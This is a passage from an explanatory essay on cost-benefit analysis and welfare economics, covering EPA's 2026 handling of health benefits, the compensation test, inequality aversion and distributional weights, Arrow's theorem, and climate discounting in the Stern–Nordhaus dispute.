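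The same analysis still gives costs in dollars. EPA estimated that the rule would save turbine operators a net $34 million to $87 million over its first eight years, scaling down future sums by 3 percent a year. The savings come from allowing large, efficient turbines to emit more nitrogen oxides, which form ozone and fine particles. EPA acknowledged this harm but gave no figure for it. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called finalising a rule without pricing its health benefits "a major break from precedent".

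In February 2026 EPA repealed a set of limits on toxic pollution from coal plants. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026) examined EPA's decision not to monetise the health harms in that case too. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) lists heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer among the known effects of breathing particles. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reported that EPA neither quantified these effects nor gave them a money value.

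EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits. But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reported that the turbine rule came with no analysis of health benefits. In LAist's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, Jeff Holmstead, who once ran EPA's air pollution office, said that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to put money values on both costs and benefits.

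The health effects are uncertain, but EPA did estimate costs that were also uncertain. It did not know how many efficient turbines companies would build, so it assumed two to four in every five years and gave a range of savings. It could have given a range for health effects too. Anyone who compares the dollar figures will in effect count a missing benefit as zero, which is almost certainly further from the truth than a rough estimate. Outside economists have continued to make such estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in losses from extra air pollution.

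EPA may also separate the effects of pollution above the national air quality standards from effects below them, because it treats the standards as the line between clean air and an "unacceptable level of pollution". The agency's head sets those standards to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Scientists can estimate how many people fall ill at each level of pollution, but whether a margin is adequate depends on how much illness is tolerable. EPA's argument from uncertainty would not apply to an unbiased reasoner who knew the exact number of illnesses, but the reasoner would still have to decide how much preventing each illness is worth, and whether illnesses caused by air that meets the standards count for less.

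### What money values leave out

Some people refuse to put a price on certain things. If a survey asks how much they would accept to let a road run through their ancestors' burial ground, they may reply that no sum would be enough. If the analyst takes one such answer literally, the loss is infinite and no benefit can justify the road. Analysts often discard these answers as protests, and then the people who care most have no effect on the total.

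Hansson answers that a government has to make comparisons that people find impossible, whether or not it expresses them in money. No one can say exactly how many cases of childhood diabetes are as bad as one death, but a health minister who funds a diabetes clinic instead of an ambulance has acted on some answer. On his view, cost-benefit analysis makes these comparisons explicit. He is right that governments cannot avoid them, and that is a good reason to write them down, but it gives us no reason to think that willingness to pay is the correct way to make them.

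People who believe in rights object to making some of the comparisons at all. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls cost-benefit analysis in its purest form a "consequentialism of money", meaning that it judges policies only by their results and measures those results only in money. He contrasts it with moral views that rule out some trades because they would violate people's rights. The US government once declined to ban mobile phones in cars, based on calculations that drivers would pay more to talk than other people would pay to avoid the risk of being killed. Critics replied that some Americans would die because of other people's phone calls, and that drivers' willingness to pay could not justify this.

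An analyst might try to include rights by asking what people would pay to have them respected. Posner and Sunstein favour counting moral commitments in this way. But defenders of a right want it to hold even when others would pay more to override it. With this method, if drivers would pay more to talk on the phone than pedestrians would pay to have their right to safety respected, the analyst would recommend letting drivers make calls.

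What people would pay may also reflect what they have learned to live without. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often adjust their desires to what seems possible. Someone in the poorest group who has always lived with dirty air might offer only £100 to keep the waste plant away, while someone with the same income who grew up with clean air might offer £500. Equalising incomes would not immediately remove this difference. To correct for it, an analyst would have to decide what the first person ought to want, or would want if they had lived a better life.

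The same person can also have different preferences as a consumer and as a citizen. Mouter and his colleagues asked people to trade travel time against accident risk. Some spent their own money, some voted on a tax that everyone would pay, and some advised the government how to spend its existing budget. Those advising on the budget gave safety substantially more weight relative to travel time than the others did. This may be because one person's contribution makes little difference to a public good, or because people apply different standards when they think about what a government should do. The experiments cannot show which answers should guide policy. Mouter suggests that a politician who thinks the government's job is to correct market failures might use people's choices about their own money, and one who thinks it has other goals might use their advice on the existing budget.

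Hansson adds that analysts tend to leave out effects that are hard to predict or quantify, such as social isolation or tension between classes. A study of one decision can also mislead by ignoring related ones. The best plan for a country's roads, for example, may be a poor choice if railways could carry the traffic. Some defenders of the method reply that analysts can put a price on anything, including inequality, though Hansson notes that they mention this possibility far more often than they act on it. Others say that the analysis covers only part of a decision, and that politicians should weigh the rest separately. This second answer is more realistic, but it concedes that the analysis alone cannot settle which policy is best.

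Hansson also lists as a problem the method's assumption that a benefit to one person can fully make up for a harm to another. Even a larger benefit need not cancel out the harm, because the person harmed still suffers it.

### Whether the method takes sides

Nyborg accepts cost-benefit analysis as a measure of a population's total net willingness to pay, meaning what people would pay for a project minus what it costs them. She doesn't accept it as a verdict on the project, so she recommends calling the result "total net willingness to pay" rather than "net benefits" or "social value", which suggest that it shows what is best. Politicians could then use it as one fact among many. For most decisions she prefers what Norwegian advisers have called cost-impact analysis, which lists a project's costs in money and its other effects in whatever units make them clearest, such as birds saved or fatal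 accidents prevented. For the waste plant, such a report would give each group's income, the harm the plant would do and perhaps the three sums of money, but it would not pick a site.

Finkel, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, thinks value judgements are hidden throughout the method. He groups them into five kinds: treating unequal things as equal, insisting on averages, assuming that effects grow in straight lines, filling gaps with zeros, and presenting part of the picture as the whole. He illustrates the first with guidelines on amniocentesis, a prenatal test that slightly raises the risk of miscarriage. The guidelines recommend the test from the age at which the chance of finding a disorder equals the risk of miscarriage, which treats the two outcomes as equally bad. A woman who thinks one is five times worse than the other would choose a different age.

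Another of Finkel's examples is that analysts treat tiny risks and tiny costs differently. They sometimes round a risk of less than one in a million down to zero, but they count a cost of $6 per person, which adds up to $1.8 billion across 300 million Americans. If a statistical life is worth $6 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk is also worth $6 to each person. Finkel wants agencies to disclose such choices, for instance by reporting that other controls would save more young people but fewer old ones. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* reports that he has identified 65 value-laden decisions in the course of a policy analysis. He still considers the method worthwhile if analysts think harder about these choices.

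Brian Mannix, of George Washington University, defends cost-benefit analysis more strongly. According to the Hastings Center's summary, he considers it a "normative science", a largely objective method for identifying the public's values about a policy. He thinks it can determine which actions are in the public interest, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Benefit-Cost Analysis & Emerging Technologies* (2018). He also opposes making developers of a new technology prove it is safe before anyone can use it.

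When an analyst finds that people would pay £500 to avoid a waste plant, the analyst is reporting their values and need not share them. Two careful analysts could get the same figure whatever their own politics. But calling the sum of these figures "the public's values" adds the judgement that people's values should count in proportion to what they would pay. A ballot also records the public's values, but it gives each person one vote and may favour a different site. In *The Ideology of Efficiency*, the economist Daniel Bromley (1990) similarly argues that a policy analyst can be objective but that economic efficiency has no claim to objectivity as a goal.

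The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath offers a different defence of cost-benefit analysis, one that does not treat it as a science. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis as an Expression of Liberal Neutrality*, he looks at how governments apply the method, and to which problems, and interprets it as the state's attempt to avoid taking sides between controversial views of the good life. Suppose that hikers love a forest for its silence, loggers value the work it provides, and a religious group thinks it sacred. A government that asked what each group would give up for the forest could make a decision without ruling on whose view of it was correct. Many philosophers reject cost-benefit analysis because they take it for a kind of utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. Heath argues that it looks utilitarian only when people consider it in isolation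 from how governments use it.

Governments' use of the method gives this interpretation some support. They apply it to roads and pollution but hardly ever to abortion or euthanasia, which Dutch guidelines treat as matters of dignity and morality. The interpretation also explains why an analyst might respect a preference without approving of it.

But Heath's defence relies on the moral premise that a state ought not to take sides between views of the good life. Supporters of neutrality usually accept that this is a moral premise. Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* describes them as considering neutrality a requirement of justice and an extension of religious tolerance. Someone who thinks a government should promote a true religion or a noble way of life will reject the premise without making a factual error. Heath can reasonably reply that he is defending the method as fair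 to citizens who disagree, and that it can be fair without being free of moral premises. But that defence does not help a reasoner who has to do without moral premises.

The premise is also not enough to justify choosing willingness to pay over other methods. The government could choose a site for the waste plant by drawing lots, which would give each group a two in three chance of avoiding the plant. It could also use the same money value for everyone, in which case the sites would tie. Neither procedure relies on a view of what makes a life good, and neither singles out the poorest group. To prefer willingness to pay, a defender of neutrality needs the further premise that people's present incomes are a fair basis for deciding how much their wishes count.

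## Adding up gains and losses across people

Knowing how every person would fare under each policy is not enough to rank the policies. Compared with policy A, policy D gives each of the poorest £6,000 more and each of the richest £10,000 less, and somebody has to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses. English economists used to decide this by comparing people's satisfaction. They assumed that an extra pound satisfies a rich person less than a poor one, so a government could raise total satisfaction by moving money from rich to poor. In the 1930s, several economists tried to recommend policies without comparing satisfaction between people, hoping to avoid value judgements.

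### Robbins on comparing satisfactions

Lionel Robbins challenged the older method in 1932. He agreed that people can rank the things they want, but denied that anyone could show scientifically that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. An economist can observe two people each paying £3 for a sandwich, but cannot tell from their behaviour which of them enjoys it more.

Robbins later told a story about an official in India who explained to a high-caste Brahmin the utilitarian rule that everyone's happiness counts equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he did not think science could settle the disagreement.

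Robbins thought people compare satisfactions all the time. He was content for economists to assume that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction and work out what follows, as long as they did not present the assumption as a scientific finding. He also wrote that economists could speak on ethical questions, just as botanists may have views on the layout of gardens. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, quotes him describing the comparison of rich and poor as "interesting as a development of an ethical postulate". His position was milder than a common account suggests. That account, which HET Website's *The Paretian System* repeats, is that he wanted economists to stop studying social welfare altogether.

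Mongin finds two arguments in Robbins: that nobody can test comparisons of how satisfied different people are, and that such comparisons are ethical. If they are only untestable, they might still be factual, and an unbiased reasoner who knew every fact would then know how satisfied each person was. The economist Ian Little argued in 1950 that they are factual and that people make them by observing how others behave. This is plausible in clear cases. Someone who says that a man with a broken leg is suffering more than a man with a mild headache seems to be describing the two men rather than expressing a moral view.

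But a reasoner who knew everyone's satisfaction could not conclude from that alone that policy should maximise the total. In 1944 Abba Lerner argued for equal incomes, reasoning that since nobody knows who has the greater capacity for satisfaction, equal shares give the highest expected total. Milton Friedman asked what Lerner would do if a hundred Americans turned out to get far more pleasure from the same income than everyone else. Maximising the total would then mean giving those hundred people enormous incomes. Anyone who still wanted equality must have a reason other than maximising the total.

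### The compensation test

Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, objected in 1938 that Robbins's standard would leave economists with nothing to recommend. His example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports into Britain. Repeal made bread cheaper but cost landowners money, so an economist who refused to compare their losses with other people's gains could not support it. Decades later, Robbins answered that he would defend repeal because it extended markets and people's freedom to choose. This defense avoids comparing people's satisfactions but assumes that freedom is valuable.

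When a policy makes someone better off and no one worse off, there are no losses to weigh against the gains. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. Judged by income, a move from A to C is a Pareto improvement, but no move between B, C and D is. Even the principle that Pareto improvements are good is a moral premise, though a widely accepted one. Mongin notes that the economist Abram Bergson called it a "value proposition" in 1938.

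Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the Pareto criterion to policies that harm some people. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), Hicks compared the economist's problem to taking a temperature with a different thermometer for every person, each working on different principles. The economist could use his own thermometer instead, but Hicks thought that was what prophets and social reformers do. Averaging the readings would require weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set to another. He believed the compensation test made both approaches unnecessary and put welfare economics on a secure basis.

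The table applies the test to the four policies. The amounts are in thousands of pounds and cover one person from each group.

| Change | Total gains | Total losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 8 | 14 | Fails |
| A to C | 5 | 0 | Passes |
| A to D | 10 | 10 | Fails, because the gainers would have nothing left |
| B to C | 17 | 6 | Passes |
| B to D | 8 | 2 | Passes |
| D to C | 11 | 6 | Passes |

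When money is the only good and transfers cost nothing, a change passes the test exactly when it raises total income. So the test ranks these policies as someone would who gave every pound equal weight, whoever receives it. Hicks had described equal weights as "just one possible system of weights like the rest".

### Two states that each beat the other

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can give contradictory results when there is more than one good. Suppose X and Y consume only bread and wine, and each would rather have one loaf and one bottle than two loaves or two bottles. In state 1, X has two loaves and Y has one bottle. In state 2, X has one loaf and Y has two bottles.

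In a move from state 1 to state 2, X loses a loaf and Y gains a bottle of wine. Y could then give X one bottle. X would have a loaf and a bottle, which X prefers to the original two loaves, and Y would have one bottle, as in state 1. If Y gave slightly less than a full bottle, both could be better off than in state 1. State 2 therefore passes the test against state 1.

Now suppose they start in state 2 and move to state 1. X gains a loaf and Y loses a bottle. X could hand one loaf to Y, who would then have a loaf and a bottle and prefer them to the original two bottles. X would still have one loaf, and could also gain by keeping a few crumbs of the loaf given to Y. So state 1 also passes the test against state 2.

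The compensation test can rank each of two states above the other because it compares what people could have in one state with what they actually have in the other. Scitovsky proposed counting a change as an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. Under that rule, neither of the two states beats the other. But William Gorman showed in 1955 that the stricter rule can still produce an inconsistent ranking, in which state P beats state Q and Q beats state R, yet P does not beat R. Paul Samuelson proposed preferring a state only if it offers more for everyone however people divide the goods. This avoids the contradictions but leaves many pairs of policies unranked.

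### Compensation that nobody pays

Little objected more simply that if a reform makes the rich richer and the poor poorer, the poor gain nothing from the fact that the rich could have compensated them. He doubted that many people in England would agree that such a reform necessarily made the community wealthier.

Suppose the country has policy D and is considering C. Each of the richest would gain £11,000, while each of the poorest would lose £4,000 and each person in the middle group would lose £2,000. If the richest compensated the others for these losses, incomes would be £16,000 for the poorest, £44,000 for the middle group and £95,000 for the richest. The richest would have more than under D, and nobody would have less. But C with these transfers is a fifth policy. It may well be better than D, but that does not show that C without the transfers is better than D.

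HET Website describes three replies. One is to require the gainers to compensate the losers, which turns the change into a Pareto improvement. But governments can seldom identify every loser, and the taxes that fund compensation may reduce output. Hicks recognised this second problem and thought many reforms with small gains would fail once economists allowed for it.

Hicks later suggested that if a society always follows the test, people who lose from one reform will gain from others. That is possible but not guaranteed, as the siting of the waste plant showed.

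Kaldor and, later, Scitovsky defended the test more modestly, as a way to find out which changes are economically possible. Politicians would then decide which changes to adopt and whether to compensate anyone. This defence is sound, but it means that the test does not identify the right policy. Hicks had already conceded in 1939 that whether to pay compensation is a question of distribution, and that no principle for answering it could be generally acceptable.

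### Putting the judgement into a formula

Bergson and Samuelson preferred to state the value judgements openly. They used a social welfare function, a rule that turns the situations of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes for society. Economists often use this one, where y is a person's income and Σ means adding up over everybody:

W = Σ y^(1−η) / (1−η)

The number η, called inequality aversion, measures how fast the value of extra income falls as a person gets richer. An extra pound for someone with income y has a value of y^(−η). If η is 0, every pound counts the same. If η is 1, an extra pound counts ten times as much for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £100,000, and if η is 2, it counts a hundred times as much. To compare total welfare under different policies, economists add up y^(1−η)/(1−η) across people. When η is 1, this formula would divide by zero, so they use the sum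 of the logarithms of income instead.

The next table gives W for one person from each group, with incomes in thousands of pounds. Totals can be compared only within a row. When η is above 1, the totals are negative, and the one closest to zero is the best.

| η | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 144 | 155 | 150 | C |
| 0.5 | 38.97 | 39.68 | 39.99 | 40.24 | D |
| 1 | 10.60 | 11.03 | 10.84 | 11.06 | D |
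| 1.5 | −1.149 | −1.003 | −1.085 | −1.012 | B |
| 2 | −0.135 | −0.092 | −0.117 | −0.096 | B |

For example, when η is 1, the entry for D is ln 16 + ln 44 + ln 90, or about 11.06.

Policy C is best when η is below about 0.38, D from there to about 1.16, and B above that. Policy A is never best, because everyone has more under C. We can find these thresholds by comparing the policies' sums of y^(1−η). The larger sum is better when η is below 1, and the smaller sum is better when η is above 1. At η = 0.37, the sum is 33.632 for C and 33.613 for D, so C is better. At η = 0.38, it is 32.302 for C and 32.304 for D, so D is better. At η = 1.15, the sum is 1.73589 for B and 1.73579 for D, so D is still better. At η = 1.16, it is 1.67426 for B and 1.67430 for D, so B is better.

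These thresholds are easier to judge as trades. At η = 0.38, it is worth taking up to £2.40 from someone on £100,000 so that someone on £10,000 gains £1. At η = 1.16, it is worth taking up to about £14.50. As η rises without limit, the ranking comes to depend only on the income of the poorest, which is highest under B.

### Whether anyone can measure η

If η were a fact about people, an unbiased reasoner would know it and could use the formula without a moral premise. Economists do estimate η from behaviour, for example by finding the secure salary that a worker considers just as good as a risky job. Suppose the risky job will pay either £20,000 or £80,000 with equal chances. For a worker who cared only about average pay, the equally good secure salary would be £50,000. For a worker whose satisfaction follows the formula, it would be £40,000 if η is 1 and £32,000 if η is 2.

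A worker's choice among jobs shows only how that worker compares one of their own incomes with another. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income for everyone, but each of the richest feels any percentage change in income three times as strongly as other people do. This difference would not affect their choices among jobs, but it would mean that moving from D to C raised total satisfaction. The richest would gain 3 × ln(101/90) = 0.346, and the other two groups would lose ln(16/12) + ln(44/42) = 0.334 between them. If everyone felt changes equally strongly, the richest would gain only 0.115, and total satisfaction would be higher under D. Robbins raised this problem, and data on risky choices cannot resolve it.

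Surveys that ask people how satisfied they are come closer to comparing one person with another. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used such surveys to estimate η at about 1.3. The estimate is informative if equally satisfied people give roughly the same answers, a factual assumption that researchers can partly check.

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would leave a moral choice to make. Suppose researchers proved that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, equally for everyone. Someone who wants the greatest total satisfaction would set η at 1 and choose D. Someone who thinks a gain in satisfaction matters more when it goes to a person who has little might accept the same measurements but set η at 1.5 and choose B. A defender of strong property rights could also accept them and deny that governments should use the formula at all.

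Some economists instead infer η from tax systems, by working out what value would justify the rates governments charge. This can reveal the judgement implicit in a country's taxes but cannot show that the judgement is correct. A reformer who thinks the rich pay too little will not accept their current tax rates as evidence of what they ought to pay.

### What governments use

Governments that adopt η in cost-benefit analysis usually turn it into distributional weights. An analyst multiplies each person's gain or loss by (reference income / person's income)^η. If η is 1 and the reference income is £40,000, the weights are 4 for the poorest group, 1 for the middle group and 0.4 for the richest. Each group in the waste plant example would pay 5 percent of its income to avoid the plant, so the weighted harm would be £2,000 at every site. At η = 1.4, the weighted harm would be about £3,480 near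 the poorest group and £1,390 near the richest, so the plant would go near the richest.

Distributional weights can decide which towns get help. In *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Liscow and Sunstein (2024) imagine a rich and a poor community that each ask the federal government for $40 million to reduce wildfire risk. Without weights, the analysis favours the rich community because its property is worth more. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights would make a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare at every income.

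The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guidance on appraising policies, suggested an η of 1.3 for weighting gains and losses to different income groups. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, however, assumes a value of 1.0 for comparing present with future benefits. It also cites the estimate of 1.3 by Layard and his colleagues, and one of 1.5 by Ben Groom and David Maddison.

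In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to analyse regulations. A November 2023 revision allowed them to use distributional weights and recommended an η of 1.4. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the government's expert reviewers thought the draft's changes on distribution were ill-advised. Opponents of weights commonly argue that taxes redistribute income more cheaply than regulations do, so regulators should maximise the total and leave its division to the tax system. That argument is strong if legislators do adjust taxes to help those who lose from a regulation, but it is open to Little's objection if they don't.

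According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, under which agencies describe distributional effects separately from the totals. The White House's list of OMB memoranda shows no further revision up to June 2026. The table shows which of the four policies would be best with each official value.

| Guidance | η | Best policy |
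|---|---|---|
| Treasury guidance on discounting | 1.0 | D |
| Green Book, 2022 edition, for income groups | 1.3 | B |
| Circular A-4, 2023 revision | 1.4 | B |
| Circular A-4, 2003 version, now back in force | No weights, which has the same effect as 0 | C |

The American rules are especially awkward for policies meant to redistribute. D's gains and losses compared with A cancel out, so any cost of administering it would make it fail an unweighted analysis. In November 2026 Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from the White House's requirements because the required analysis ignores the distributional goals behind such rules (extract in Speck 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*).

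Britain has moved towards greater use of weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) includes distributional effects in a policy's social value, and Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed its stronger encouragement to use weights where relevant. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, a study of how it might apply them. The value of η may also change. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, uses an η of 1.25 for its main results on catastrophic risk. The Treasury can decide whether to accept the review's recommendations.

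### Arrow's theorem

The reasoner might avoid choosing η by having each citizen rank the policies and combining the rankings with a neutral rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no such rule can meet a short list of conditions that look modest.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. If people in the example ranked the policies by their own incomes, a majority would prefer D to each of the others. But suppose the richest group prefers B to D, despite losing more money, because B gives all the help to the poorest. Leaving out A, the rankings are now:

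| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | B | D | C |
| Middle | D | C | B |
| Richest | C | B | D |

Two of the three groups prefer B to D, two prefer D to C, and two prefer C to B. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle and do not identify a best policy.

Arrow considered every rule that turns individual rankings into a social ranking. The social ranking has to compare every pair of options and be transitive, meaning that if D is at least as good as C and C is at least as good as B, then D is at least as good as B. He also imposed four conditions:

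- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else prefers.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule meets all of these conditions.

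The rankings in the table also show how the proof works. Suppose a rule always follows the poorest and middle groups when they agree. Both prefer D to C, so society must rank D above C. If society also ranks B above C, it has sided with the poorest group against the other two. If it does not, it ranks C at least as high as B, so by transitivity it must rank D above B, which sides with the middle group against the other two.

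One group has therefore prevailed alone on one pair of options. Independence means it prevails on that pair whatever people think of the other options, and Arrow proved that it must then prevail on every pair. We can then divide that group in two and repeat the argument until only one person is left, who is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Each condition in Arrow's theorem expresses a view about how a society ought to decide. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to accept any ranking, even one based on racial hatred, so anyone who thinks such preferences should not count will reject it. The Pareto condition requires the rule to follow unanimous preferences, even if people formed them under deprivation or if following them conflicts with individual liberty, as Amartya Sen showed it can. Non-dictatorship rules out government by one wise person, which some philosophers have favoured. The demand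 for a complete ranking is also disputable, since a society might reasonably leave some options unranked.

Independence excludes information that many people would consider relevant, even though it looks more technical. Suppose each group gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. With the rankings in the table, all three policies get three points. If the richest group now moves D above B, D gets four points and C still gets three. Society now ranks D above C instead of equally, although no group has changed its mind about D and C. Someone who thinks that a policy's place in people's full rankings indicates how strongly they support it may find this acceptable, but someone who fears that voters will misreport their views of B to help D won't.

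The theorem shows that anyone who wants a rule has to give up at least one of the conditions, and choosing which one requires a judgement about what matters most. This does not mean that all policies are equally good or that societies cannot make reasonable decisions.

### Which comparisons to allow

Arrow's rules use only people's rankings of the options, which don't show how much better off anyone would be or whether one person is worse off than another. Sen showed in 1970 that adding the strength of each person's preferences does not remove the impossibility if those strengths can't be compared between people. Comparisons between people do remove it, and the rules that become available depend on which comparisons an evaluator allows.

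Suppose an evaluator can tell who is worse off than whom but not by how much. The evaluator can then choose the policy that is best for the worst-off, which is B, but cannot add up gains and losses.

Now suppose the evaluator can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses but not their overall levels of welfare, and so can add up the changes but cannot say who is worst off. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, moving from D to B gives the poorest group a gain of ln(18/16) = 0.118. The middle group loses ln(44/40) = 0.095 and the richest group loses ln(90/86) = 0.045, for a combined loss of 0.141. D therefore produces more total welfare.

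Mongin credits this work with letting economists argue about moral rules by examining the comparisons each rule needs. If Robbins was right that no such comparison is scientific, an evaluator who uses one has to assume it. If Little was right that they are factual, an unbiased reasoner could make all of them and so could apply either rule. The reasoner would know that B is better for the worst-off and D gives the higher total, but would still have to choose between them. Harsanyi argued that impartiality favours the total, while the philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst-off. Sen also pointed out that both rules judge a society only by its members' welfare, so they take no account of how people came by their incomes.

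## Effects in the future and effects that are uncertain

The income table shows each policy's effects as immediate and certain. Most real policies also affect people not yet born, in ways nobody can be sure of. To include those effects, an evaluator must decide how much a gain or loss a century from now matters compared with one today, and how to judge a policy that might do harm.

### Discounting

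Economists convert future sums into present ones with a discount rate. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains the idea with a loan. If money earns 3 percent interest, £100 today becomes £103 in a year, so £103 in a year has a present value of £100. Over t years at a rate r, the scaling compounds:

present value = future value / (1 + r)^t

The usual formula for r comes from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the work behind it in 1928:

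r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η is inequality aversion, the same number used to rank the four policies, now applied to people who will be richer because they live later. If g is 2 percent, an extra pound loses about 2 percent of its value each year when η is 1, and about 4 percent when η is 2. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, even if that person is no richer than people today. If δ is 1 percent, welfare in 100 years counts for 37 percent as much as the same welfare now.

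Future growth is a matter of fact, so an unbiased reasoner would know it. If growth is negative, future people will be poorer, and under the formula their losses may count for more. But no forecast can determine η, which sets how much less a gain counts when it goes to someone richer, or most of δ, the rate at which later welfare is discounted. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to count people's welfare for less just because it comes later.

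### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed a 2006 report on climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government. Stern called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus (2006) replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that this advice depended "decisively on the assumption of a near-zero social discount rate". Nordhaus favoured cuts that begin modestly and grow.

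Stern set δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, and expected growth of about 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) reports that Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5 percent in 2008, while *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) gives 3 percent for his 2007 analysis. A common simplification of his position combines the 1.5 percent figure with an η of 2 and growth of 2 percent, which gives a rate of 5.5 percent. The middle rows of the table swap the two growth forecasts to show how much of the difference between the rates they explain.

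| Values of δ and η | Growth | Discount rate | Present value of £1,000,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (0.1%, 1) | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| Stern (0.1%, 1) | 2% | 2.1% | £125,000 |
| Nordhaus (1.5%, 2) | 1.3% | 4.1% | £18,000 |
| Nordhaus (1.5%, 2) | 2% | 5.5% | £4,700 |

Stern's present value is about 53 times Nordhaus's when each uses his own growth forecast. It would still be more than 26 times as high if both expected growth of 2 percent.

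A gap this large can reverse the result of a cost-benefit test. Suppose that policy C gets its extra income from burning coal. Compared with policy A, it gives one person from each group a combined gain of £5,000 this year, but in 100 years the pollution costs somebody £100,000. At 1.4 percent that loss counts as £24,900, so C fails the test. At 5.5 percent it counts as about £470, so C passes, as it does at any rate above about 3 percent.

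Stern's δ, the annual rate at which he discounts later welfare, combines a factual estimate with a moral judgement. He argued that the only good reason to count later welfare for less is that there may be nobody left to enjoy it. His rate of 0.1 percent a year corresponds to roughly a 90 percent chance that humanity survives the next century, and an unbiased reasoner could replace that estimate with the truth. The moral part is his judgement that being born later is no reason for a person's welfare to count for less, so he added nothing to δ for it.

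Critics have tried to show that this zero has absurd consequences. In a simple model where savings earn 4 percent a year and are the only source of growth, the best share of income to save is (4% − δ) / (η × 4%). With Stern's values for δ and η, the present generation should save 97.5 percent of its income. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*, Nordhaus imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that Stern's method would justify spending about $7 trillion today, or 15 percent of the world's yearly consumption, to remove it.

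These are serious objections to Stern's combination of numbers, but they do not show which number is wrong. Raising η to 2 while leaving δ at 0.1 percent lowers the savings rate from 97.5 percent to about 49 percent. Anyone who rejects the higher rate as too much to ask has made a judgement about what the living owe to their descendants.

The formula also uses η for both inequality between contemporaries and inequality between generations, and an evaluator may not want the same value for both. Someone who chose policy B because they set η at 2 wants to take a lot from the rich to help the poor. If later generations will be richer, the same η implies that this person should do less for those generations. An evaluator can avoid this by using a separate number for each kind of inequality, but would then have to make two moral choices instead of one.

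### Whether market rates avoid the moral choice

Nordhaus chose his δ together with η so that his model would match how economies behave, and he did not present δ as a moral view. He objected that Stern's assumptions were inconsistent with "today's marketplace real interest rates", meaning interest rates after inflation. Economists call Nordhaus's approach descriptive because it takes the discount rate from what people do, whereas the prescriptive approach, which Stern followed, takes it from ethics.

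The best argument for discounting at market rates is that money spent on preventing future harm could be invested instead. Suppose a government can spend £20,000 now to prevent a loss of £1,000,000 in 100 years. Invested at 5.5 percent, the £20,000 would grow to about £4.2 million by then, more than four times the loss. Someone who cares about future people as much as Stern does should then prefer the investment. But this works only if the money stays invested for a century and the returns reach the people who suffer the harm. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) links the argument to the Kaldor-Hicks test and acknowledges that nothing guarantees the compensation. It adds that societies do leave their successors knowledge and infrastructure. That is true, but they might leave those things whether or not they damaged the climate.

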